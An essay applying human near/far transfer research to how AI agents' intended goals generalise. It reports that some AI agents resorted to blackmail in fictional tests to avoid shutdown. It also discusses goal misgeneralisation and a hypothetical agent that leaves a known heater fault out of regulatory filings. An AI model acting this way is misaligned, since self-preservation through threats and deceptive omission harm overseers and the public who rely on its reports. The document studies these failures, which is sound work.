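# Near and far transfer as a framework for how intent generalises in learned agents

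## What near transfer, far transfer and intent generalisation mean

Transfer of learning is the effect of learning in one situation on performance or conduct in another. For example, a person who can drive a car learns to drive a truck sooner, and a student who has studied mathematics is better prepared for physics. Educational psychologists have studied transfer since the early twentieth century, largely because schools depend on it. Schools teach with exercise books and simple tests, and hope that pupils will apply the learning at home and at work. Psychologists call transfer *near* when the new situation closely resembles the original one, and *far* when the two differ greatly.

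AI developers face a similar problem. They train a model on a limited range of situations and then release it into a much wider one. There, the model may lose its competence, or it may stay competent but stop doing what its developers intended, which is harder to notice and can do more damage. If developers could use the psychologists' distinction, or one of the finer classifications built on it, to predict which new situations put good conduct at risk, they would know which situations to check.

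### Transfer in people

Perkins and Salomon (1992) point out in the encyclopaedia article *Transfer of Learning* that all learning involves a little transfer, because no later occasion is quite the same as the first. Even the room or the time of day will have changed. The term becomes useful when learning might not carry over to a new situation. One of their examples is a student who shows a grasp of grammar on the English test but not in everyday speech.

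Transfer is positive when earlier learning helps and negative when it gets in the way, as when someone learning a foreign language keeps the word order of their own. *Learning and Transfer* (US National Research Council, 2000) illustrates negative transfer with an experiment by Luchins and Luchins. Participants had three jars of different sizes and unlimited water, and had to measure out a given amount. Some first practised on five problems that could all be solved by filling the second jar, then pouring off the volume of the first jar once and that of the third jar twice. Participants then got problems that had a shortcut. For example, with jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18, they could just add 15 and 3, though the practised method also worked (39 − 15 − 3 − 3). Among adults, 74 per cent of those who had done the practice problems used the longer method on problems like this,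 compared with none of those who had not.

Perkins and Salomon regard negative transfer as a minor problem for education, since learners correct for it as they gain experience. That correction depends on further practice with feedback, which an AI agent may not get once it is deployed.

For Perkins and Salomon, a garage mechanic shows near transfer when repairing an engine in a new model of car whose design is much the same as before. A chess player shows far transfer when applying the maxim "take control of the center" to politics or investment. The National Research Council defines near transfer as transfer from one school task to a highly similar one, and far transfer as transfer from school subjects to settings outside school. The two accounts would often agree, but the first depends on how alien the new situation looks and the second on where it occurs. Perkins and Salomon concede that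 near and far are "intuitive notions that resist precise codification" and imply no strict measure of closeness.

Their hardest case to classify as near or far is transfer between two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves rings of different sizes among three pegs. In the other puzzle, three extraterrestrial monsters pass crystal globes to one another under logically equivalent rules. The puzzles have almost complete *structural similarity* (likeness in the underlying relations or method of solution) but very little *surface similarity* (likeness in wording, objects or setting). People who have solved one puzzle usually don't see the connection or carry their strategy over to the other, but they can use it once somebody points the connection out.

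A claim about *transfer distance*, or how much a new situation differs from training, means little without a stated measure. Machine-learning researchers have started to provide one. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rank programming problems by how much they share with a training example, and use "near transfer" and "far transfer" to describe how language models perform on them.

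### How a trained agent comes by its behaviour

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks with many uncertain steps and interact with its environment, for example by creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. An agent's *policy* is the learned rule it uses to turn observations into actions. A policy gives the probability of each action a in each state s of the environment, written π(a | s). An agent that cannot see the whole state has to act on its observations, and perhaps on what it retains from earlier ones. When a language model acts as an agent, an action might be a passage of text or a call to a piece of software (a tool).

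Developers train a policy in stages. In *pre-training*, which comes first and takes the most computing power, the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *fine-tuning*, the next stage, as training on additional data to adapt the model to a task or make it more useful generally. Two methods matter most here. *Imitation training* teaches a model to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. For language models, this usually means supervised fine-tuning, in which developers supply example responses. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model on rewards for its own attempts. The rewards may come from people's judgements of the output or from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is correct.

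Both methods substitute something measurable for what the developers want. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains the difficulty using self-driving cars. Developers want safe and comfortable driving, but nobody knows how to write that as a formula, so they train the car's model to predict what human drivers do. But many human drivers roll through stop signs. Worse, the average score hides rare events. A model can earn a better overall score by predicting ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better, even if it gives equal odds to hitting a rare hazard and steering around it.

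A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters later. Situations that the training data does not represent are *out-of-distribution*. Researchers use the first term loosely, so Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make it more precise for RL by dividing a single step of interaction into five components: the agent's starting state, how it observes that state, the mechanism that turns its policy into actions, how the environment responds, and how rewards arise. A shift requires a change in at least one of these. In their experiments and in the published benchmarks they examined, no method did best under every kind of change, so good results under one shift do not establish robustness under another.

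This scheme identifies what has changed but does not by itself show how large the change is, which is what "near" and "far" are meant to convey. For current language models, measuring that distance first requires choosing which stage of training to measure from. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the usual stages as pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, RL from human feedback and RL against checkable results. A situation may be far from the fine-tuning examples and still resemble thousands of pre-training documents.

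### Competence and intent

*Capability generalisation* is whether an agent remains competent in a new situation, and *intent generalisation* is whether it still pursues what its trainers meant it to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between an agent's "intended objective", the reward that training was meant to make it seek, and its "behavioral objective", the one it appears to seek when conditions change. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that fitted the training data but was not the intended one. In the paper's best-known example, a video-game agent kept running skilfully to the end of the level after the researchers had moved the coin it was supposed to collect.

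Training can fail to determine which goal a model learns, even if every reward and label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Suppose a human engineer labels all the training code correctly. Then a policy of predicting the correct label and a policy of predicting the engineer's label score equally well throughout training. The two policies give different answers only on code that would fool the engineer. Nothing in the training data favours one over the other, so which one the model learns depends on something else, such as which is easier to learn.

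Here, "intent" means what the trainers wanted, whether or not the agent itself has intentions. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, instead defines alignment by the AI's motives, as distinct from its knowledge or ability. He calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", but admits that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people attribute to them in some contexts. With an animal, an observer can start from a fair guess about its drives, such as feeding or fleeing, and work back from its actions to its beliefs. With a language model, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the drives are themselves in dispute, so the observer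 often knows neither the goals nor the beliefs.

Researchers can study goal misgeneralisation without settling any of this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it entirely through behaviour. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, perhaps just a better prompt, gets it to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour as performing the task well without any tuning. The intended goal has misgeneralised when the model is capable of it in the new setting but behaves there in a way consistent with some other goal. The definition doesn't require the model to have an inner representation of a goal or a desire to reach it. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and it leaves open how much tuning counts as a little.

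What the trainers wanted can be vague too. Christiano thinks "what H wants" is an even more problematic phrase than "trying". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose breaking the trainers' wishes into many specific requirements, each with its own measure of failure, range of situations and limit on acceptable failure. They would then measure intent generalisation by the probability that the model breaks a requirement drawn at random from the whole family, including requirements that played no part in training. Once a model meets a requirement, doing still better on it does not lower this probability, so smooth ordinary driving cannot make up for collisions. A tester can estimate the probability, but, as they acknowledge, someone must still choose requirements that capture what people want.

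### The fault-reporting assistant

In a hypothetical example, a firm that makes electric heaters fine-tunes a language model on chat transcripts in which an assistant tells customers about product faults. A customer asks why a heater will not switch off, and the assistant replies that the thermostat in that heater model can stick and that the customer should unplug the heater. The assistant does this well. The firm then connects the same language model to its complaints database and a regulator's filing system, and uses it as an agent to write and file the firm's safety reports. The fine-tuning data contained no such reports. The trainers' intent in both jobs is honest disclosure.

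The agent could fail through incompetence, for example by counting the same complaint twice or putting the serial numbers in the wrong field. It could also file a punctual, well-organised report that leaves out the thermostat. The regulator might not be able to tell whether the agent had failed to find the complaints or had found them and left them out. The definition from Shah and colleagues suggests testing this by adding a line to the instructions that asks for every known fault. If that is enough to bring the thermostat into the report, the agent already had the capability.

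The move from chat to filing has features of both near and far transfer. The heaters, faults and facts are the same, and in both jobs the agent tells somebody who relies on the firm what is wrong with its product. But the filing's reader is an official, and the agent writes a formal document at the end of a long series of steps. No customer is asking a question, so the agent has to raise the fault unprompted. Candour may also lead to a product recall, whereas in chat it led to an awkward conversation.

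The answer also depends on which rule the assistant learned. It may have learned to tell people about faults that could hurt them, or more narrowly to answer customers' questions accurately, or to satisfy whoever gives the instructions. An outsider who sees only the transcripts cannot tell which, because the instructions in the chats always came from a customer with an interest in the truth. In the new job, they come from the firm. An assistant that learned the first rule would treat the regulator as another person who needs to know about the faults. An assistant that learned the last rule may do the opposite of what it did in the chats, even if the reports are worded like them.

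In current alignment training, developers reinforce good behaviour in selected situations and assume that the same tendencies will appear in real ones. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) divides this assumption in two, one part about changes in the situation and the other about changes in how the model is deployed. The fault-reporting assistant undergoes both changes at once.

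It has a real counterpart at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the safety training of Claude 4 consisted overwhelmingly of chat without tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on a small set of chats in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas, again without tools, reduced misconduct in those tests to about zero. Both sets of training data were chat and the tests were the same, so the step from chat to tool use cannot by itself explain the difference in results.

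### Two questions and four views

Brown and Young pose the general problem as predicting what an agent will do in unfamiliar situations, given its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones. For the near–far distinction and its successors, that problem divides into two questions. The first is whether different people using a taxonomy of transfer would place the same shift, such as the one from chat to filing, in the same category. The second is whether evidence of how human learners transfer what they have learned can be used to predict what trained agents do under such shifts. A taxonomy might sort cases consistently without helping to predict behaviour, since people could agree that a case is far and still have no idea whether the agent will be honest in it.

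Four views are relevant to both questions. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that learning carries over only where tasks share elements. If so, the assistant's honesty will carry over to its reports to the regulator only to the extent that filing one uses the same specific facts and skills as answering a customer. A second view is that learning carries over when the principle is understood, so an assistant that has learned why faults must be disclosed can disclose them in a format it has never seen. A third view, which the psychologists Barnett and Ceci developed into a taxonomy, is that distance has several dimensions. On this view, "near" and "far" are too coarse, and changes in subject matter, setting, purpose and medium should be assessed separately. The fourth view is that goals and skills carry over separately. If they do, the assistant may write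 excellent reports that leave out the thermostat, and a measure of distance that predicts the quality of its reports may not predict their honesty.

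## The view that learning carries over only where tasks share elements

Around 1900, many teachers defended Latin and geometry on the grounds that hard study strengthened general powers such as attention, memory and reasoning, which pupils could then apply to anything. Edward Thorndike and his colleague Robert Woodworth doubted that such general powers existed. They tested whether practice at one task improved performance on another that was almost the same, since the effect of a general power should have been easiest to find there.

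### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested people on one task, trained them on a closely related one until they had clearly improved, and then repeated the test. In one experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they repeated the test on a set of shapes, without feedback. With one exception, they had improved less on the test shapes than on the training rectangles, and less on unfamiliar shapes than on familiar ones.

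Even within the training task, people improved unevenly, becoming better at judging particular sizes rather than size in general. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 but only 3.1 for areas of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth examined six sets of results for such jumps and could rule out chance as the cause in four.

Other participants practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, then took tests in marking other kinds of words. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded from the whole series that words like "attention" and "accuracy" each cover many separate abilities, and that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". They proposed that practice carries over from one task to another only where the two have identical elements. An element could be a piece of knowledge, as when someone who has learned what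 49 square centimetres looks like as a rectangle uses it to judge a triangle. It could also be a habit, like that of the one exceptional participant, who had noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it whatever the shape.

That last explanation exposes a weakness in the theory, because Thorndike and Woodworth identified the shared habit after they had seen the transfer. If a theorist can always find a shared element once transfer has occurred, no result could count against the theory. Their experiments also measured only how well people did on the second task at first, and they acknowledged that practice on one task might help people learn another faster.

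Thorndike later studied the question in schools. For *Mental Discipline in High School Studies* (1924), he gave about 8,500 American pupils an intelligence test, repeated it a year later and compared the gains of pupils who had taken different subjects. The differences between subjects were small, and Latin had no special advantage. Pupils with high scores at the start gained the most, whatever they studied. Thorndike argued that Latin owed its reputation to the able pupils who chose it. His pupils had chosen their own courses, however, so he had to adjust for differences between them. The study also could not show how schooling as a whole affects intelligence, because all the pupils were at school.

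### Making the elements countable

The theory needed a way to identify elements before the test. Mark Singley and John Anderson supplied one in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989). They described a skill as a set of *production rules*, each of which pairs a condition with the action to take when it is met. Two tasks overlap to the extent that they use the same rules.

A simplified example is correcting a typed document with two kinds of editor. A line editor, common on early computers, changes text through typed commands. A screen editor lets the user move a cursor to the word to be corrected.

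| Production rule | Line editor | Screen editor |
|---|---|---|
| If the manuscript shows a correction, set out to make it | Yes | Yes |
| If a word must change, find it first and then change it | Yes | Yes |
| If the word is on another line, type a search command | Yes | No |
| If the word is on another line, press the arrow keys | No | Yes |
| If the line is found, type a command with the old and new words | Yes | No |
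| If the cursor is on the old word, delete it | No | Yes |
| If the old word is gone, type the new one | No | Yes |
| If the text matches the manuscript, go to the next correction | Yes | Yes |

A user of the line editor already knows three of the six rules needed for the screen editor, an overlap of 50 per cent. If each rule takes ten minutes to learn, a novice needs an hour to learn the screen editor and the line-editor user needs half an hour. A screen-editor user learning the line editor already knows three of its five rules, an overlap of 60 per cent. On this measure, the transfer distance between two tasks can depend on which one is learned first.

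Singley and Anderson tested the idea on people learning text editors. Those who had mastered one line editor needed little practice to use a second, even though its commands were different. They saved less time when they moved to a screen editor. The number of shared rules predicted these differences well. Most of what carried over between the line editors was knowledge of how to plan and carry out a correction, so a shared element can be quite abstract. Allowing abstract elements makes the theory more plausible than Thorndike's version, but also brings it closer to the rival view that people transfer principles.

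The count still depends on the analyst. Someone who split "find the word first and then change it" into two rules would get an overlap of 4/7 instead of 3/6. Two analysts who agreed on the method could therefore disagree about the distance, though both would have to commit to their counts before seeing the results.

### Detterman's case against transfer

In "The Case for the Prosecution", the opening chapter of *Transfer on Trial* (1993), the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that transfer is rare, and that when it does occur the two situations are usually very alike. In his view, many of the experiments that seemed to show transfer between less similar situations had prompted people to make the connection. In some of the best-known, by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, many more people solved a problem by analogy with a story once the experimenters had told them to use the story. Detterman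 thought this showed people following instructions. He advised teaching people exactly what they need to know.

*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, divides transfer into three steps: a student must recognise that earlier knowledge is relevant, recall it accurately and apply it to the new case. A hint supplies only the recognition, so someone who succeeds after a hint must still have learned something that fits the new problem. Being reminded of the story would not help someone who had never studied it.

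A hint can reveal knowledge that a person would not have used unaided. Whether that counts as transfer depends on whether someone will be there to give the hint. For the fault-reporting assistant, an instruction to report every known fault is such a hint, and a developer can easily add one to every job. But the developer has to foresee which reminder each job needs, so Detterman's objection still applies to the cases nobody foresaw, which worry developers most.

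### Working memory, chess and music

This century, the largest body of evidence on far transfer has come from attempts to improve thinking in general. Some programmes train working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds. In a typical exercise, trainees go through a series of items and judge whether the current one matches the item two places back. Other programmes teach chess or a musical instrument. If general mental powers exist and training can strengthen them, these programmes should improve reasoning and schoolwork.

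Researchers usually express the result as a standardised effect size, g. This is the difference between the average scores of the trained group and the control group, divided by the standard deviation (with a slight correction for small samples). An effect of 0.12 on an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 is a difference of 1.8 points.

The choice of control group can greatly affect a study's result. A *passive* control group does nothing special, so its members get none of the attention, novelty or expectation of improvement that come with a new programme. An *active* control group does some other engaging activity. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017), by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, cites their earlier review of chess lessons, which found an average effect of 0.34, and 0.38 for mathematics alone. But hardly any of the studies in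 that review had an active control group. When Sala and Gobet compared chess lessons with lessons in draughts or Go, chess had no significant advantage in mathematics.

In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) found that the effects of chess, music and working-memory training were all smaller in better-designed studies. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) compiled the far-transfer results for each kind of training, all calculated by the same method. The right-hand column below shows only comparisons with active control groups, corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings.

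| Training | Far-transfer effect, all control groups | Far-transfer effect, active control groups, corrected for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typically developing children | 0.13 (25 samples) | 0.01 (15 samples) |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 (44) | 0.00 (27) |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 (32) | 0.01 (16) |
| Music, children | 0.19 (36) | −0.02 (17) |
| Chess, children | 0.13 (9) | 0.01 (3) |

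For near transfer, Sala and Gobet, in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, found small to medium gains on memory tasks. The gains were larger the more a task resembled the training, as the theory of identical elements predicts. A trial with four-year-olds found an especially wide gap between near and far transfer. According to *Is Cognitive Training Effective for Improving Executive Functions in Preschoolers?*, 25 sessions of visual memory training improved performance on a similar memory test by 0.89, compared with a passive control group. On a measure of abstract reasoning, the trained children did slightly worse than the control group (−0.16).

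The same review classes a test of memory for spoken words, on which the children gained 0.22, as far transfer. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) counts memory tests as near transfer from working-memory training. Two reviews of the same kind of training would therefore put the same test in different categories. Gobet and Sala may still be right that near and far transfer are usually easy to tell apart for most pairs of tasks.

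Many researchers in the field reject averaging over such different programmes, because the average could hide one kind of training that works. Sala and colleagues tested this with a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the averages from separate meta-analyses and compares how much they differ with how much they would differ by chance. For all control groups together, the averages had a variance of 0.00129, while sampling error alone would produce about 0.00235, which left no variance for differences between programmes to explain.

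Gobet and Sala's conclusion that far-transfer effects "do not exist" is stronger than the evidence allows. The corrected figure for chess rests on three samples. Sala and colleagues point out that a typical study had about 20 people per group but would need about 175 to detect a realistic effect of 0.30. Pooling small studies gives a good estimate of the average effect, but weaker evidence that no programme differs from that average.

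The figure for music has also been challenged directly. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalysed Sala and Gobet's data and found a significant positive effect. They objected that the original analysis had left out tests close to what the music pupils practised but kept tests close to what the control groups practised, which would put music at a disadvantage. The dispute is partly about which tests count as near, which is a matter of judgement that cannot be settled statistically.

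Longer courses offer a more serious counterexample. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, an online review, describes a controlled trial in the 1980s with 895 Venezuelan pupils aged about 13. Some took a course in decision-making four days a week for a year. Compared with pupils on a different course, they gained 0.35, 0.43 and 0.11 on three tests of general ability. A sceptic can answer that a year of lessons in reasoning will include many exercises like the questions on ability tests, and that the uneven gains suggest this. That is plausible, but unless somebody counts the overlap between the lessons and the tests, it is the same after-the-fact search for shared elements that weakened Thorndike and Woodworth's account.

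### Arithmetic in the market and at school

A 2025 *Nature* study by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues, described in MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work*, suggests that learning can fail to carry over even when the underlying problem is the same. Researchers posing as shoppers in Kolkata bought vegetables from 201 working children. A purchase might be 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, paid for with a 200-rupee note. By the second attempt, the children got such sums right between 95 and 98 per cent of the time. On a standard written test, only 32 per cent of them could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number.

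The researchers then looked for transfer in the opposite direction, from school to market. Among 200 pupils from Delhi schools who did not work in markets, 96 per cent could solve typical problems on paper, but only 60 per cent could do so in a pretend market, even with unlimited time and a pencil. In a further experiment with a time limit and no paper, 85 per cent of working children solved a market problem, compared with 10 per cent of children who did not work in markets.

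The two kinds of sum seem to have been different skills for the children, even though an adult would see the same arithmetic in both. The market children made heavy use of round numbers. They would probably work out 43 × 11 as 43 × 10 plus 43, whereas pupils at school learn to set the numbers out in columns and follow a fixed procedure. Those methods would share few production rules. So the study fits the theory well, provided that the elements belong to the learner's method and not to the problem as an expert sees it. Anyone who judged the distance from the problems alone would have called this near transfer and predicted success.

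Banerjee offers another interpretation, that the school pupils "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it". If so, better teaching would have let them use the arithmetic in the market, much as Charles Judd had argued from an experiment with darts in 1908. The results fit both explanations, because none of the children received teaching designed to make them understand. The children were also not assigned to markets or schools at random, and may have differed in other ways.

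Some of what the children learned in the market still carried over to written problems. When both groups had pencil and paper, 45 per cent of the market children solved the school-style division and subtraction problems, compared with 59 per cent of the school pupils. Without any aids, about a third of the market children solved a word problem about buying vegetables, while fewer than 1 per cent of the school pupils did.

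### Schooling and the ACTIVE trial

The strongest evidence against a strict version of the view comes from ordinary schooling. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies with more than 600,000 participants. They included only studies that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of brighter children to stay at school longer. Some compared people just before and just after a country raised its school-leaving age. Each extra year of education added roughly one to five points to intelligence scores, depending on the design, and the benefit seemed to last into old age.

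This is much more than working-memory training has achieved, but a year of school also provides hundreds of hours of practice in many subjects. A defender of identical elements can add that intelligence tests draw on vocabulary, arithmetic and the habit of answering set questions, all of which schools teach. There is some independent support for this from an earlier study with Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015), in which Ritchie found that gains in specific skills explained the effect of education better than a gain in general intelligence did. If so, schooling works by teaching many elements, and people who have learned enough of them will do better on many tests they were never taught to take, which can look like a stronger general ability.

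The ACTIVE trial randomly assigned 2,802 Americans aged 65 or over to training in memory, reasoning or speed of visual processing, or to no training. Each course had up to ten sessions over five or six weeks, and some participants later had booster sessions. Soon after training, 87 per cent of the speed group, 74 per cent of the reasoning group and 26 per cent of the memory group had reliably improved at what they had practised. Evidence of transfer to less similar tasks was weak. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019), in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training*, observed that such training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

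The latest follow-up, *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026), seems to challenge that. *Impact of cognitive training* traced 2,021 of the participants through American health-insurance records. Among people who had speed training and boosters, the rate of dementia diagnosis was 25 per cent lower than in the control group (confidence interval 5 to 41 per cent). Speed training without boosters had no significant effect, nor did memory or reasoning training.

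In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, the statistician Baptiste Leurent criticises the study because none of the three training groups as a whole differed significantly from the control group. The positive result came from one of six smaller comparisons, with no adjustment for the number of tests. Only people who had completed at least eight sessions could have boosters, while the control group included everyone, so the boosted group may have been healthier to begin with.

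The last of these objections does not apply to one comparison. Some of the people who had completed the speed training were randomly selected to be offered boosters, and they had a 19 per cent lower rate of diagnosis than the rest. The confidence interval ran from a 34 per cent reduction to no difference, so this is suggestive at best. Even a firm result would not establish far transfer, because training might protect the brain from disease, as physical exercise may, without any learned skill carrying over to new tasks. Driving is a better test of transfer, and Coe and colleagues cite evidence that speed-trained participants caused fewer collisions. But driving also requires rapid visual search and divided attention, which the training exercised.

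Together, the findings support a moderate form of the view. Transfer depends heavily on overlap between tasks, short training rarely improves performance on tasks very different from those trained, and an expert's sense that two tasks are alike does not reliably predict whether a learner will connect them. The evidence does not show that broad training is useless, or that the shared elements must be small and concrete.

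### What the view predicts for imitation-trained agents

Applied to AI, the view implies that imitation training gives a model many separate rules and no general disposition such as honesty. The model would then behave as intended only in cases that share elements with the demonstrations. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested children's honesty in many different situations and drew a similar conclusion about them.

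The fault-reporting assistant shows how this could happen. Suppose the chat transcripts taught it a rule of the form "if a customer asks about a fault, disclose it". In the filing job, no customer asks anything, so the rule's condition isn't met, even though the assistant still has the knowledge and can describe a thermostat clearly. An instruction to list every known fault would come closer to meeting that condition.

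The example also shows a limit of counting shared rules. Suppose that filing a good report takes ten rules and the chats taught nine of them. The 90 per cent overlap is a good guide to how little further training the assistant needs, but a poor guide to its honesty if the missing rule is the one that starts the disclosure. Each shared rule saves some learning time, but without that one the assistant would leave the thermostat out of the report, however many of the others it had learned. To predict conduct, a developer would have to know which elements are missing as well as how many.

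The view predicts that training will have no effect on tasks that share no elements with the training tasks. On those tasks, the agent should act as it would have without the firm's transcripts, honestly or not depending on its earlier training. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the training itself supplies the unwanted goal. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by having the model write the same reports before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on honest chats makes the reports less honest, a lack of shared elements cannot be the reason.

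On this view, good conduct should also vary between similar cases, as accuracy did between areas of 41 and 42 square centimetres. An assistant might disclose faults in heaters but omit equally dangerous ones in kettles, so its average score over a few product types would be weak evidence of how it would handle another. The remedy, following Detterman, would be to demonstrate honest reporting in the reports themselves, across as many kinds of case as the firm can foresee.

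All of this depends on identifying the elements. Singley and Anderson wrote out the rules for using text editors, but nobody can yet work out a language model's rules from its internal workings. Any count of shared elements would also have to include what the model learned in pre-training. Researchers can instead measure how closely new cases resemble the demonstrations in wording, task or method, and check whether good conduct declines as the resemblance does. It would count against the view if training on a narrow set of examples changed conduct in cases that shared almost nothing with them on any measure chosen beforehand. Anthropic's finding that training on chats about ethical dilemmas reduced blackmail by agents may be such a case. A defender could say that the chats and the agent tasks draw on the same abstract rules about how to treat people, but would need to name those rules before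 the next experiment and predict where their influence should stop.

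## The view that learning carries over when the principle is understood

The American psychologist Charles Judd thought that Thorndike paid too little attention to what the learner understands. Two people can practise the same task, and one may acquire a habit while the other also learns why it works. When the task changes, only the second can tell what to do differently. On this view, someone who understands a principle can apply it to any case it covers, even if the case looks unfamiliar.

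This view partly overlaps with Thorndike's, because he counted general principles and ideas about method among his identical elements. The two views differ most over responses that a learner has never practised. A shared element is something the learner already knows or does, whereas someone who understands a principle should be able to work out a new response from it.

### Darts and air guns

In an experiment that Judd described in 1908, boys of about eleven threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target was not where it seemed to be. Only one of the two groups had heard an explanation of this refraction. At first the explanation made no difference, because all the boys had to learn to throw the dart. The experimenters then reduced the water to four inches. The boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others went on making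 large errors.

The National Research Council calls Judd's experiment one of the most famous early studies of learning with understanding, but Judd reported it in very little detail. He did not say how many boys took part or give any scores, and he had matched the groups only by teachers' opinions of how bright the boys were.

Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment in 1941 with 90 boys aged about 14. They replaced the darts with an air gun, because darts bounced off the water and 45 per cent of practice throws missed a seven-inch target from eight feet. Each boy shot at a target under six inches of water until he had hit it three times in a row, then did the same at two inches. Before shooting, some boys read a short explanation of refraction. Others also read, in one extra sentence, that an object in deeper water lies farther from where it appears to be.

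| Group (30 boys each) | Average shots to master six inches | Average shots to master two inches |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| Explanation of refraction | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| Explanation with the sentence about depth | 7.73 | 4.63 |

Hendrickson and Schroeder concluded that knowing the theory helped transfer, but their figures support a weaker claim. Reading the explanation seems to have given the boys a head start in working out where to aim, without making practice at one depth much more useful at the other. At two inches, the boys with the fullest explanation needed 1.40 fewer shots than those with none, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But they had already been 1.37 shots ahead at six inches, and all three groups, including the boys who had read nothing, improved by about 3.1 shots from six inches to two.

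The best-informed boys still needed four or five shots on average to get their aim right at the new depth. Because they understood refraction, they knew which way to correct their aim, but not by how much.

Max Wertheimer's work on geometry lessons, which the National Research Council also describes, shows a sharper contrast. Some pupils learned a formula for the area of a parallelogram. Others learned to see that moving a triangle from one end to the other turns the shape into a rectangle. Both groups could do the usual problems, but when given unfamiliar figures, the first group said "We haven't had that yet" and only the second could find the areas.

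### The radiation problem

Most later research on this view has used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet.

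Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether people could get this idea from a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so the general divides the army into small groups that take different roads and arrive together. In one experiment, students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test. They then tried to solve the radiation problem. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 students solved it. Without the hint, only 3 out of 15 did.

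The two groups remembered the story equally well, so forgetting cannot explain the difference. In another experiment, students read the story during a break from working on the problem. Even then, only 35 per cent went on to find the solution before receiving a hint.

Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that researchers compare results with and without a hint to separate noticing that an old case is relevant from applying it. Most of these students could apply the story but did not notice that it was relevant. Detterman's objection that a hint merely gives people instructions to follow is too strong in this case, because the hint left out which story to use and how to use it.

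In 1983, Gick and Holyoak gave some students a second story, in which a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a ring of people throw buckets of water at the same time. Students who described how the two stories were alike solved the radiation problem more often. Catrambone and Holyoak repeated this in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (1989) and added a group that read both stories without comparing them.

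| What students had read | Solved before a hint | Solved in total, with a hint if needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 8% | – | Gick and Holyoak |
| Fortress story and two irrelevant stories | 20% | 92% (separate group) | Gick and Holyoak |
| Fortress story alone | 41% | 76% | Gick and Holyoak |
| Two relevant stories, not compared | 16% | 74% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
| Two relevant stories, compared | 47% | 68% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
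| Two compared, then 30 minutes on another task | 11% | 71% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
| Two compared, then a week's delay | 7% | 47% | Catrambone and Holyoak |

Most of these groups had fewer than 20 people, and comparisons between the two papers are risky. In the later paper, comparing the stories made students about three times as likely to solve the problem unprompted, but no more likely to solve it once they had a hint. Comparing the stories therefore seems to have helped students more with noticing the connection than with applying it.

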